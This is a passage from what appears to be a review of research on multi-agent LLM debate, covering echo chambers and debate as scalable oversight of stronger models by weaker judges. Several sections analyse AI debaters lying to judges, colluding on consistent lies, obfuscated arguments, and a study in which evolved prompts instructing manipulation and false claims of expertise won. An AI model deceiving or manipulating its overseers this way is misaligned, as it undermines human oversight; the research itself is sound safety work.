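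Oh and colleagues then tried to improve both the first preference and the debate. In their method, DReaMAD, the model first restates the game's rules and works out a general strategy. Each agent then writes its own prompt for the debate, so that the agents approach the problem differently. Without any debate, the first step raised the share of best moves from about 43% to 52%, averaged over four games and five models. In full games against GPT-4o, the whole method had a 19% higher win rate than standard debate.

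In a further test that isolated the effect of different prompts, agents with different self-written prompts won more often on two of the games than agents that shared one improved prompt. All the agents ran on the same model and had the same goal of winning for their team, so different prompts helped even without competing objectives. The advantage mostly disappeared on common-sense questions. With GPT-4o, DReaMAD scored 83.9%, standard debate 84.3% and a majority vote 84.8%.

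### Quality and variety in creative work

A loss of variety matters most when variety is part of the goal. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had five copies of a model debate for two rounds on four kinds of task: scientific ideas, argumentative essays, practical problems to solve with everyday objects, and creative writing. Another copy then picked the best response. The researchers ran every task 15 times and had a much larger model grade the results.

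They measured variety across the final responses from five separate sessions with a score from 1 (all five have the same meaning) to 5 (all five are completely distinct). The table shows their results averaged over the four tasks.

| Method | Quality, Qwen3-8B | Variety, Qwen3-8B | Quality, Gemma-3-12B | Variety, Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 69.8 | 1.96 | 78.1 | 2.18 |
| One agent revising its work | 72.3 | 1.99 | 81.2 | 2.18 |
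| Best of five, no debate | 71.2 | 1.96 | 79.3 | 2.16 |
| Standard debate | 77.8 | 1.91 | 83.2 | 2.08 |
| Creative-MAD | 77.8 | 2.41 | 82.9 | 2.56 |

Standard debate improved quality and slightly reduced variety between sessions. Picking the best of five responses without debate left variety almost unchanged, so the discussion caused the loss, not the final selection. The cause of the quality gain is less clear, because no condition had five agents revise their responses alone before the judge picked one.

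Within a session, the five agents' responses became more alike in every round. This doesn't necessarily make separate sessions more alike, although Nguyen and colleagues argue that it must. The agents in each session could agree completely on a story that differs from every other session's. The proof assumes that the sessions converge on similar responses, which is plausible if the model's default tendencies lead every session in the same direction.

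Creative-MAD, an alternative to standard debate, gives each agent a lasting style of thinking, such as analytical, emotional or practical, and shows it only the two peer responses least like its own. This produced much more varied outputs than a single agent, at about the same quality as standard debate. In a small test, people judged its outputs more varied than those of standard debate on 35 of 40 tasks. Showing agents less similar responses also increased variety on its own. For scientific ideas, Qwen's variety score was 2.75 when agents read the two most similar responses, 2.88 with two random ones and 3.04 with the two least similar.

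Agents can also lose facts as they come to agree. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave agents different facts about disputed moral cases and news issues, and assigned each a yes or no position. After three rounds, a GPT-4.1 group's responses together contained 27% to 47% of the facts that could change how someone saw the issue, compared with 62% to 78% for Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5. The agents' positions also converged, and their final stances tended to follow the base model's leaning. The measure counts a fact as lost if no agent repeats it in the latest round, so some of the decline may only reflect shorter or more general responses.

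### Where a shared objective could matter

A shared objective isn't needed to explain why agents drift toward the model's default. Taubenfeld and colleagues changed the direction of the drift by retraining the model without changing the agents' instructions. Their Republican and Democrat agents also drifted when they argued against each other, so assigning opposed views did not prevent it. But those agents had nothing to gain from winning, so the experiments don't show how opposed objectives would affect the drift.

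A shared aim could more easily push a group to an extreme. In Okawa's formula, an instruction to reach agreement would presumably raise λ, which could move a group past the threshold even if its bias stayed the same. In the study by Bandaru and colleagues, the shared aim was to persuade an outsider, which may encourage forceful statements whatever views the partisans started with.

The argument that a shared objective causes echo chambers is strongest for creative work, where debate can reduce variety. Nguyen and colleagues' debate prompt told every agent to improve on its peers' ideas by "synthesizing their best elements into a stronger concept". Five agents that follow this instruction will produce similar work even if none of them defers to the majority. But the researchers never tested debate without the instruction, and Creative-MAD restored variety by changing the agents' thinking styles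 and reading material. Qian did vary the instruction in debates among GPT-5.6 models, and the results suggest that a shared aim can make what agents say more alike than what they decide.

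## Theoretical arguments for and against opposed objectives

Opposed objectives come from the original proposal for debate before a judge, not from research on echo chambers. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) asked how a person could train a system whose answers are too complicated for them to check. They suggested making two systems compete, so that each has a reason to point out flaws the person would miss.

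### The zero-sum argument

In their game, two agents see a question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one agent gains, the other loses.

In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice proposes Alaska for a vacation and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The agent that is behind can win only by bringing up something the judge hasn't considered, so the judge hears the facts that matter most.

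The argument for opposed objectives depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a lying debater usually loses, and the best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. Irving and colleagues hope that both debaters would then try to tell the truth in every Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither debater can do better by changing only its own.

Irving and colleagues use prime counting to show how a weak judge could catch a lie in a long calculation. There are 168 primes up to 1,000, with 95 below 500 and 73 above. Suppose Alice claims there are 170. She must also give a count for each half, and if the two counts add up to 170, at least one is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, Alice splits it again, and after about ten splits they disagree about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to check the sums and test that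 number. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect play, a judge limited to fast calculations could settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time.

This proposal rewards debaters for winning during training, rather than only instructing them to win. It also lets them choose their own answers, which may be the same, so neither has to defend a lie. In competitive debate as Chen and colleagues define it, each debater is assigned a side, and a debater assigned the wrong side can win only by misleading the judge. Objections to assigned sides therefore don't always apply to the original proposal.

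### Why the debaters do not share a reward

Irving and colleagues considered and rejected rewarding both agents when both act honestly. Nobody has a definition of honesty that a program could apply, so the reward would depend on how honest the agents appeared. Two agents with a common reward could then tell mutually consistent lies. Suppose two agents know that the total in the socks-and-dishes problem is 180, but the judge expects 120. They could present matching arguments for 120 and both collect the reward. In a zero-sum game, either could win by mentioning Jack's 60 dishes.

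This objection applies to rewards that depend on a judge's impression. A developer with an answer key can reward both agents for the right answer, so agreeing on a falsehood earns the agents nothing. Irving and colleagues were concerned with questions that have no answer key.

Competition may not prevent a joint lie if the agents also share a preference. In *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, Sornwanee (2026) models agents that each want a person to choose their answer but also slightly prefer that the person be wrong. The agents announce one of two possible answers in turn. If they disagree, the answer with more supporters wins, and the truth wins ties because the evidence for it is slightly stronger. All the agents tell the truth if their number is even and lie if it is odd.

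The cases of two and three agents show why. If the first of two agents lies, the second can tell the truth and win the tie, so the first tells the truth too. Three agents cannot tie, so if the first two disagree, the third decides the outcome and picks the lie. The first two therefore lie from the start. The pattern reverses if the truth is slightly harder to argue for and the agents slightly prefer the person to be right. Real agents are unlikely to calculate this precisely, but the model shows that the benefit of competition can depend on small details of the game.

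### Equal skill and shared blind spots

If Alice is much more capable than Bob, Alice may be able to tell lies that Bob can't refute. Irving and colleagues therefore suggest using the same model for both debaters and training it against itself, as developers have done with programs that play Go.

This makes the debaters equally skilled but gives them the same blind spots. An opposed objective gives Bob a reason to look for Jack's dishes but doesn't help Bob see them.

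Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, puts this into a formula. Let K be the best score that the stronger model can reach alone, and let η measure the relevant knowledge that only the other model has. The most that debate can add is

Δ = √(K² + η²) − K.

If K is 0.6, then an η of 0.6 adds 0.25, an η of 0.1 adds less than 0.01, and an η of zero adds nothing. Two copies of a model have an η of zero, so Young concludes that debate between them has no advantage over a single model critiquing its own work.

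The formula assumes that each model already gives the best answer its knowledge allows and that the judge scores every answer correctly. Real models often fail to use what they know, as Tsui's test with the word "Wait" showed. An instruction to attack an answer might also prompt them to use that knowledge. Real judges also make mistakes, and the original proposal is meant to help them. If one copy knowingly lies, the other has the same knowledge and can tell the judge about the lie. But an echo chamber forms around an error that none of the agents recognizes. The case for opposed objectives among identical agents is therefore much stronger for deception than for shared mistakes.

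Using models with different knowledge creates another problem, because opposition may keep them from combining what they know. In an example that follows Young's proof, an answer scores 1 if both models contribute what they know, 0.6 if both argue only for their own position, and 0.2 if only one contributes. Each model's payoff is this joint score plus a bonus for arguing its own position. If the bonus is below 0.4, both contribute. If it is above 0.4, the model that speaks first argues its own position, the other does the same, and the answer scores 0.6. This result assumes that competition rewards models for withholding what they know. A judge who rewarded new facts would encourage them to share it.

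### A judge who can follow the decisive step

The judge must recognize which statement settles the question, but doesn't need to know the answer. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. One debater names the first faulty step, and the debaters narrow their disagreement to a single inference. The judge might be able to check that inference without understanding all the terms in it.

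Irving and colleagues also list reasons why this might fail. People tend to accept arguments for conclusions they already believe, and they may lose track of a long debate even if they could check each step separately. Some questions require weighing many pieces of weak evidence, while a debate follows one line of argument. They think experiments are needed to find out whether people are good enough judges. Results with AI judges may not carry over to people, since *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a difference between the two.

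A judge who can't verify a claim can only go by how convincing it sounds. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that the incentive to persuade such a judge may conflict with the search for truth. *When does debate help a weak judge?* recommends testing whether the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and whether the judge responds to criticism by verifying the answer or just takes the critic's word.

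### Lies that are expensive to refute

In the primes example, Bob has to know which half of Alice's count is wrong. If neither debater can do the count, Bob may have good reason to doubt the total without knowing where the error is. If the error is in a single number and Bob guesses at each of ten splits, his chance of finding it is about 1 in 1,000.

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, describe the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into many plausible smaller claims, at least one of which must be false, without either debater knowing which. Such an argument may take little effort to produce and a great deal to refute, so the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie doesn't always hold.

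*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) solves the problem for arguments that don't depend too heavily on any one part. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob then has about a one in four chance of finding an error by checking one of the 66 at random. But if Alice says that exactly 50 papers support the claim, a single error could overturn it, and a random check might have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding that error. The protocol lets Bob object that the argument is too sensitive to single errors, and Alice then loses.

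If each check has at least a one in four chance of picking a false claim, and the debaters must go through three levels of smaller claims, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie. Repeating the debate makes catching it very likely. Honesty is then a dominant strategy, which is a debater's best choice whatever the other does. This is a strong result in favor of opposed objectives, but it covers only questions that debaters can break down in a robust way, so a true claim that depends on 50 papers out of 99 would lose. It also treats the final human judgments as correct. Li, Xun and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can only ask for human judgments and makes no assumptions about how people reach them.

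### The babbling objection

Chen and colleagues argue that opposed objectives can make debate useless even when the debaters have useful information for the judge. In their model, two debaters disagree about a yes-or-no question, and the judge has already seen their first answers and reasoning. The three forms of debate differ in what the debaters try to maximize.

| Form of debate | What each debater maximizes | Equilibrium assumed in the ranking |
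|---|---|---|
| Competitive | The chance that the judge chooses its side | The worst for the judge |
| Consensus-seeking | The chance that both debaters give the same answer | The best for the judge |
| Collaborative | The information its message adds about the right answer | The best for the judge |

Competitive debate has been compared to cheap talk, economists' term for a game in which sending a message does not itself affect anyone's payoff. Suppose the judge is initially 70% sure that a text contains a mistake. Whatever the text says, one debater insists that there is a mistake and the other insists, just as confidently, that there is none. The judge learns nothing from this and ignores both debaters, so neither can gain by saying something else. This is a babbling equilibrium, in which the messages carry no information about the right answer. The judge answers "mistake", as it would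 have without the debate, and is wrong 30% of the time.

Let R(X₀) be the error rate of an ideal judge who uses only the debaters' first answers and reasoning, X₀. Proposition 2.4 states that the error rate of competitive debate in its worst equilibrium is

V_cop = R(X₀).

An ideal judge can always ignore the debate, so its error rate can't be higher than R(X₀), but it isn't guaranteed to be lower, because the debaters may babble. The proposition shows only that opposed objectives alone don't guarantee an improvement, so competitive debate may still help in some cases. Real judges can do worse than R(X₀), because a debater may mislead them.

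Proposition 2.6 concerns consensus-seeking debate. Let M be everything the debaters would tell the judge, and Φ(M) the part that remains after they drop whatever they disagree about. Then

R(X₀, Φ(M)) ≥ R(X₀, M),

because an ideal judge can't do better with part of the messages than with all of them. The judge does strictly worse if the missing disagreements would sometimes have changed the decision. This is a formal version of the loss of correct dissent in an echo chamber.

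Proposition 2.8 states that collaborative debate has an error rate V_col no higher than R(X₀), and a lower one whenever the messages add information about the right answer. From these results, Chen and colleagues derive the ranking

V_col ≤ V_cos ≤ R(X₀) = V_cop,

where V_cos is the error rate of consensus-seeking debate.

### How much of the ranking holds

Judging competitive debate by its worst equilibrium is reasonable, but consensus-seeking debate should face the same test. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, count a debate protocol as successful only if every equilibrium leads to right answers on almost all questions. In consensus-seeking debate, two agents that always agree that there is no mistake fully achieve their objective but give the judge no information. In its worst equilibrium, consensus-seeking debate therefore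 has the same error rate as competitive debate, R(X₀).

The proof that collaborative debate is at least as good as consensus-seeking debate also has a gap. It compares a full set of messages with a filtered version of that set, but agents with different objectives would probably write different messages.

Proposition 2.8 also overstates when collaborative debate does better, because messages reduce errors only if they sometimes change the judge's decision. Suppose a judge is 90% sure of an answer, and the messages raise this to 95% half the time and lower it to 85% otherwise. The messages carry information, but the judge gives the same answer in both cases and is still wrong 10% of the time.

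How well competitive debate works depends mainly on whether the judge can verify anything. In pure cheap talk, where the judge can verify nothing, the debaters can send the same messages whichever answer is right, and the judge reacts to them in the same way. All equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game have the same expected payoffs. So if both debaters know the right answer but can't prove it, in every equilibrium the judge's choice depends on the truth only through what the judge already knew from the first answers. This makes the objection stronger than Chen and colleagues state, but only when the judge can verify nothing.

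*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) analyzes the opposite case. Each argument in its model reveals one fact about the world, and debaters don't lie because the judge could check and penalize a lie. Each debater gains when the judge's final estimate is close to its own answer and far from its opponent's. If the answer depends on at most N facts and each debater has N turns, perfect play leads to the truth, because either debater can reveal all the relevant facts alone, even if its opponent babbles.

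However, the debate must be long enough. Suppose the question is whether an even number of switches are on, and each switch is equally likely to be on or off. A judge who has seen all but one of the switches still can't do better than guess.

Collaborative debate ranks higher largely because Chen and colleagues define its objective by assuming that the debaters value information about the right answer, which is close to what the designer wants. Irving and colleagues were looking for a reward that would produce this behavior when nobody can check the answer. Chen and colleagues suggest training debaters on the information their messages add, but calculating that reward requires questions with known answers.

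A debater can also be informative without being honest. On a yes-or-no question, a debater that always gives the wrong answer provides as much information as one that always gives the right answer, as long as the judge knows to reverse it. A judge who doesn't know to reverse the answers would be wrong every time. Chen and colleagues' procedure also checks quotations, but the formula for the objective doesn't include this check.

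*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) also finds an advantage for cooperation, in a model where debaters have to learn what convinces the judge. In one example, the debaters know the right answer to every question but one. For each of the other questions, one of two arguments proves the right answer to the judge, but the debaters don't know which. A right answer can lose if it comes with the wrong argument, so the result of a debate is weak evidence of which answer is right. In the worst case, opposed debaters propose a wrong answer in half of the rounds, while cooperating debaters do so at most once.

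Here too, the cooperating debaters' objective is to give as few wrong answers as possible, so the theorem doesn't show how to train agents to have that objective. Cooperating debaters also still need a reliable judge. Lechner and colleagues show that in some cases each mistake by the judge can lead the debaters to make several.

These objections don't refute two of Chen and colleagues' conclusions. Opposed objectives aren't guaranteed to help when the judge can't verify what the debaters say, and rewarding agreement can remove the disagreements that the judge most needs to hear. Neither conclusion shows that sharing an objective is harmful in itself, because the effect also depends on what the objective rewards. A collaborative debater that notices Jack's dishes succeeds by mentioning them, while a debater that only seeks consensus has no reason to mention them if the other already agrees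 on 120. If neither debater notices the dishes, the collaborative objective helps no more than an opposed one would.

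## Experiments with debaters on opposite sides before a judge

In theory, debaters on opposite sides should help a judge who can verify some of what they say. Researchers usually test this by assigning two debaters different answers and asking a less informed judge to choose between them. The main early experiments date from 2024, and later studies have added newer models, different ways of rewarding the debaters, and judges with strong opinions.

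These experiments measure whether debate helps the judge, not whether a group of agents escapes an error it shares. To run the socks-and-dishes problem this way, researchers would assign 180 to one debater and 120 to the other. The right answer, 180, would then be in the debate from the start, even if both copies would have answered 120 on their own, whereas in an echo chamber no agent proposes it. Accuracy in these experiments can therefore show how well a debater trying to win finds evidence for an answer and whether the judge recognizes that evidence, but even high accuracy doesn't show that opposed objectives lead agents to propose answers they would otherwise have missed.

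### Debates about a hidden story

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) designed an experiment that several later studies adapted. They paired the right answer to each question about a science-fiction story, several thousand words long, with a tempting wrong one. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, read the story and argued for one answer each over three rounds. The judge saw only the debate, not the story, but a program marked the quotations that matched the story's text so the judge could tell real passages from invented ones.

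The main measure is judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge picks the right answer. Khan and colleagues compared debate with two baselines. In one, an unaided judge saw only the question and the two answers. In the other, called consultancy, a single model argued for one answer while the judge asked it questions. The consultant argued for the right answer in half the cases and the wrong one in the rest, so a judge who always believed it would score 50%.

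| Judge | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The two debaters were copies of one model and read the same story, so opposing objectives can bring out useful evidence even when agents share a model and a source. But the experiment did not test a pair of debaters working together to inform the judge. Such a pair might have done even better, since a model that could read the story answered 92.5% of the questions correctly.

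Khan and colleagues also examined every case in which a human judge chose the wrong answer. In 67% of the errors after debates, the debater defending the right answer had picked poor quotations, often missing a passage that would have settled the question. This bears on echo chambers because the debater overlooked the decisive evidence despite having the right answer, the full text and an instruction to win. After consultancies, the most common problem, in 74% of errors, was that the judge couldn't get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer.

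Much of the judges' accuracy depended on verified quotations. Without them, accuracy fell because a debater on the wrong side could more easily make things up. When the debaters could present only quotations and no arguments of their own, accuracy was higher than in the normal debate. Letting human judges ask the debaters questions made no difference.

### Whether better persuaders help the judge

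If debate is to work with stronger models, judges should become more accurate as debaters become more persuasive. Khan and colleagues measured persuasiveness by win rate, the share of debates in which the judge picks a debater's side. Each debater argued both sides of every question, so that an easy side gave it no advantage. From the win rates they calculated Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. A debater with rating E₁ should beat one with rating E₂ with probability

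1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

A 100-point lead, for example, means a 64% chance of winning. Neither measure requires an answer key, so developers could use them to train debaters on questions whose answers nobody can check.

The researchers created 20 debaters of varying skill from four models, mostly by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the one that a separate model rated most convincing. Judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher skill ratings. Higher skill helped debaters more when they defended right answers than when they defended wrong ones. With consultants, however, judges became less accurate as the consultants became more persuasive.

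The advantage of arguing for the truth may come partly from how developers train models. Models tuned to be honest sometimes concede when researchers assign them a wrong answer, so the judge can choose correctly without comparing arguments. Khan and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing plausible wrong answers, but they note that debate may work less well with deceptive models.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found a weaker relationship between persuasiveness and accuracy across nine sets of questions. The relationship held mainly on tasks where the judge couldn't see a source text. On the other tasks, changing the debater had little effect on the judge.

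### Training debaters to win

Khan and Kenton only instructed their debaters to win, whereas Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) made winning a training reward in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters by having it debate copies of itself about stories hidden from the judge, a specially trained version of GPT-4-Turbo. The reward for each speech was the judge's expected final confidence in the speaker's side. More confidence in one side meant less in the other, so the debaters' objectives were opposed.

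Training raised the debater's estimated win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, even though the reward used no answer key. Training a lone consultant to persuade the same judge produced no such improvement. The trained debaters quoted 96% more text from the story than before, while the consultants tended to quote less and repeat themselves.

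Arnesen and colleagues varied what the judge read to find out why debate helped. They had trained the consultants in this comparison to persuade the judge without an opponent.

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant's case | 68% |
| A case for each answer, judged separately and then combined | 72% |
| A case for each answer, side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Judges were nine points more accurate with a debate than with one consultant, and seeing two consultants' independent cases side by side accounted for seven of those points. The two consultants never read each other's arguments, so neither could refute the other. Judges were also as accurate after one round of debate, which left no room for replies, as after two. Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence for Irving and colleagues' expectation that debaters would help mainly by exposing flaws in each other's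 claims.

The comparison suggests that agents may not need to discuss a question to give a judge most of the benefit of opposition. Two agents that prepare opposing cases separately can't talk each other out of a correct answer. However, someone still has to supply the opposing answers, and in this experiment the researchers did.

### When the judge has the same information

A judge who cannot read the story depends on the debaters. Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate also helps a judge who sees everything the debaters see. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were that model and three weaker ones.

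| Questions | Can the judge see all the material? | Debate compared with consultancy | Debate compared with the judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and science with a source article (3 sets) | No | Better | Better for every judge except the weakest |
| Mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge (5 sets) | Yes | Better | Slightly better for one judge, worse for two, no clear difference for one |
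| Questions about images (1 set) | Yes | Better | No clear difference |

Even on the question sets where the article was hidden from the judge, every judge did better when given the article than when reading a debate about it. On the five sets without an article, only GPT-3.5 gained from debate. Debate lowered the accuracy of Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, and of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself.

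Khan and colleagues report a similar result in an appendix. They had GPT-4 judge debates between copies of itself on ten standard benchmarks, with no hidden information. Debate scored below the best single-model method on all but TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common falsehoods. The comparison favors the single model somewhat, because they took the best of four prompting methods on each benchmark. They also found no improvement when GPT-4 debated before a weaker judge, Claude 2.

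The appendix test is closer to an echo chamber than the hidden-story debates are, because the debaters and the judge share both a model and the evidence. Debate usually did not help. A judge with the same knowledge can work out an answer without the debaters, and a persuasive argument for the wrong side may mislead it. The one benchmark that was an exception fits the hope that opposition helps against common misconceptions, but Khan and colleagues did not test why it differed.

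Consultancy is also an easy method to beat, because researchers make the consultant defend the wrong answer half of the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens consultancy to a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, but in ordinary use nobody assigns the model a wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues therefore also looked at cases in which the consultant defended the answer it would have given on its own. This answer was right on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, so a judge who always believed the consultant would have scored 88% instead of 50%.

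They compared this with debates in which one debater defended its own answer and the other had to oppose it. The judge noticed wrong answers much more often in debate than in consultancy, but the opponent sometimes talked the judge out of right ones. On the questions with a hidden article, the second effect was larger overall, so consultancy produced more accurate judgments. The urn model predicts the same trade-off for dissent that doesn't depend on the truth.

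### Critics that may agree

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, dropped the assigned sides. One copy of a model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and another copy, the critic, decided whether to agree with it. A weaker model, which could see the whole problem, then judged whether the solution was correct. Both copies could succeed, so their objectives weren't opposed.

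Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions. If 70% of the solutions are correct, a judge that approves all of them has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of 41%. The table compares debate with a consultancy in which the proposer defends its solution alone.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
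| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points |
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Logic puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |

The two small changes could be due to chance. In the three successful pairings, the judges approved incorrect solutions 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. The critics gave the judges something to test, such as an input on which a program would fail.

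According to Elasky and colleagues, the critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and if the judge tested the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them. Neither condition held in the two pairings where the critic didn't help. With only five pairings, the researchers can't separate the effect of these conditions from that of the models' general ability. Further rounds of argument after the first critique had no measurable effect.

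Of the experiments with a judge, this one is the most informative about shared errors, because no researcher told the critic which answer was right. A second copy of the same model exposed mistakes in the first copy's work without being rewarded for defeating the first copy. The tasks may have made this easier, since a critic can check a program against an example. The experiment also does not show whether a critic required to object would have found more mistakes or only raised more false alarms.

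### Judges who already have an opinion

The stories in Khan's experiment were obscure, so judges had little reason to favor either answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose claims about COVID-19 because many people have strong views on the subject. They recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about the disease and 34 skeptics. Each participant judged a claim true or false, read arguments by GPT-4o and asked questions about them, then judged the claim again. The model had relevant scientific sources to cite.

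| Judges | Before and after consultancy | Before and after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream beliefs | 63.4% → 56.0% | 64.2% → 71.1% |
| Skeptical beliefs | 59.3% → 64.3% | 62.0% → 69.0% |
| All | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |

For the skeptics, the difference between debate and consultancy after the discussion could be due to chance. Debate helped people with mainstream beliefs largely by keeping them from abandoning right answers. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies.

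The participants' mistaken beliefs resemble the misconceptions that agents share in an echo chamber, and debate corrected some of them. But the judge, not the debaters, held these beliefs, and one debater always defended the right answer with supporting sources.

Model judges may respond differently from people. Rahman and colleagues found that GPT-4o judged the debates about as accurately as people did (69.8%), and more accurately (78.5%) when they gave it a particular participant's background and beliefs and told the debaters about them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports five experiments on scientific and technological discoveries, with 507 people in total, in which debate helped people correct their judgments, especially those with low confidence. But in over 40 experiments with weaker models as judges, the effect ranged from significant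 gains to losses.

A judge's opinion can also influence what debaters argue. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, asked four models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, for their views on 145 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion. They then described a judge with the opposite view and let each model choose which side to defend. The models often switched to the judge's side, but they rarely argued against their own view when they knew nothing about the judge. An agent trying to win may therefore echo the judge instead of its peers. In these debates the opponent still had to argue the other side, but if both debaters could choose freely, both might argue the judge's side.

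When each model argued both sides, all four were more persuasive on the side they had originally favored. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Another explanation is that the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, often shared the debaters' opinion. On average, about 85% of its verdicts on a question went to the same side, regardless of which models were arguing or how they argued. A separate model, GPT-5-chat, compared individual arguments and rated those against a debater's own view as clearer and more relevant, so the better-written arguments did not necessarily win. Because the questions have no right answers, the study can't show whether debate corrected errors. It does show how a judge trained on text similar to the debaters' could bring a shared bias back into a debate between opposed agents.

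### Changing only the reward

In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) set out to compare opposed objectives with a shared one in the same debate, which none of the experiments above does. They left the models unchanged and evolved the debaters' instructions on how to argue, starting with 35 short prompts in seven families, such as logic, authority, emotional appeal and deception. In each of 20 generations, debaters used the prompts to argue for opposite answers to a question about a story that the judge couldn't see. The researchers then discarded the lower-scoring half of the prompts, and a model wrote new variations on the rest.

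In the competitive version, a prompt scored well if the judge chose its side, whether or not that side was correct. In the collaborative version, two prompts formed a team, which scored well if the judge chose the correct answer. In both versions, each debater had to defend an assigned answer.

Reedi and colleagues compared the competitive and collaborative versions by their generalization gap, which is judge accuracy on the questions used to select the prompts minus accuracy on new questions. A large positive gap means the prompts worked mainly on those selection questions. The versions differed most with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and three questions, where the gap was −2.3 points for competition and 11.7 for collaboration. With 100 questions, the same model had gaps of −0.4 and 0.2. The experiments covered three model sizes with four question counts each, and competition had the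 lower gap in 10 of the 12 comparisons.

A small gap between accuracy on the questions used for selection and accuracy on new questions is weaker support for competition than it appears. The competitive version selected prompts without using the right answers, so it could not overfit to them. Prompts with no effect on the judge would also have a gap near zero. Accuracy on new questions is a better test. The competitive prompts often matched or beat the collaborative ones on that measure, even though the collaborative prompts usually did better on the questions used for selection. But some of these tests used only three or five new questions.

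The competitive and collaborative versions also differed in more than the reward. The model that wrote new prompts was told to make them persuasive in the competitive version and truth-seeking in the collaborative one, and the collaborative version selected pairs of prompts instead of single prompts. Assigning sides also made collaboration awkward, because a debater with the wrong answer could help its team only by arguing less convincingly. A collaborator that could choose its own answer would not have had this problem.

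Selecting for persuasion also rewarded some dishonest methods. In a run with the 7-billion-parameter model and 100 questions, prompts from the deception family overtook those based on logic in the last two generations. In another example, one successful deceptive prompt simply instructed the debater to try to manipulate, and others instructed it to claim unmatched expertise and widespread support. Reedi and colleagues advise against using persuasion as the only objective and suggest also rewarding correct answers where an answer key exists.

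## Experiments comparing competitive, consensus-seeking and collaborative debate

The most direct way to test an objective's effect is to have the same models debate the same questions under different instructions. *Towards Scalable Oversight with Collaborative Multi-Agent Debate in Error Detection* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025; since retitled) reports the fullest such experiment and also ranks the three forms of debate in theory. Its results favor collaboration and make competition look very poor, but much of the gap comes from how the researchers scored the debates and when they held them.

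### One task under three instructions

The debaters had to decide whether a response written by GPT-4 contained an error. GPT-4 had done three kinds of task: writing a mathematics problem that met a list of requirements, checking whether evidence supported a claim, and deciding whether a factual question was answerable. Each kind of task had 140 responses, of which 62% to 63% contained an error.

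Chen and colleagues assigned each competing debater a verdict to defend, "error" or "no error". They used the standard procedure for consensus-seeking debate, and told each collaborating debater to point out what the other had missed. The judge was another copy of the first debater's model and could see the whole task, so the debaters had no information advantage over it.

The main measure is the F2 score. Precision, P, is the share of flagged responses that really contain an error, and recall, R, is the share of faulty responses that get flagged. The score is

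F2 = 5PR / (4P + R),

which gives more weight to recall, because a missed error is supposed to be worse than a false alarm. The table shows F2 scores on a scale of 100, averaged over the three tasks and ten runs.

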